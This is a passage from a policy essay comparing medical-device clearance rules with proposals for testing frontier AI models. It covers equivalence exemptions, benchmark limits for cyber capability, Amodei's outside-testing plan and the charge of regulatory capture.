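The companies' stated uses wouldn't reveal anything, since all three models are general-purpose. A non-inferiority test detects only losses of performance, so the new model would pass easily, because its danger comes from a gain. A reviewer who counted misuse as a safety problem could still object under the 510(k) wording, but only if they thought to test for it.

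The European test takes the right approach, and on this network it would have flagged GPT-6 Astra immediately. But the code lets developers use lightweight benchmarks, which might not have shown such a clear difference. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, a model has the same chance of completing each one, and any failure ends the attack. A model that completes 95 percent of steps succeeds in 8 percent of attacks. At 97 percent it succeeds in 22 percent, and at 99 percent in 61 percent. A benchmark of single steps would show these improvements as rises of only 2 or 4 percentage points, which a developer might dismiss as minor.

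This is the reverse of the drift in retrained devices, and it can happen within a single update.

OpenAI could hardly have used the exemption for these models anyway, because the code rules it out if known differences raise the risk. The rule works in this case because OpenAI admitted the danger by rating both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, a rating the institute's result supports.

The step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra reveals a different weakness. Both models always succeed on the network, so their success rates would be the same even if the newer one were faster or could defeat stronger defences. They are equivalent on this test, but that doesn't make the newer model safe if the first one was already dangerous. The Institute of Medicine made much the same objection to predicates in 2011. A fixed limit avoids this problem because it applies to what a model can do, regardless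 of what the previous one could do.

### Outside testing and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more direct approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Legislation would require leading AI developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

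This is closer to premarket approval than to a 510(k), because someone would examine the model itself. But a regulator applying the waiting period would still have to compare models to decide when one is "much stronger" than the last, and would face the same problems with benchmarks that are too easy or on which both models already get the top score. It would be safer to run the outside tests on every leading model and use the comparison only to decide how much further to investigate.

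The Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's call in September for a slowdown, and large companies can afford testing that would ruin a small one. Anthropic could also gain if the rules resembled what it already does.

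But an established company's motives don't show that the tests are unnecessary, and the UK institute's findings don't rely on Amodei's claims. The effect on competitors would depend on who pays for the testing and whether small developers are exempt until their models become dangerously capable.

Exemptions based on equivalence may be more open to capture than outside testing. Under the European code, a developer that already has a fully assessed model can use it to avoid some testing of the next one, while a newcomer usually has no model of its own to cite and can't see enough of a competitor's to rely on that instead. Harrison.ai's petition would have worked similarly, by exempting companies that already had a clearance. An earlier model gives a developer no such advantage if every leading developer has to pass the same outside test.
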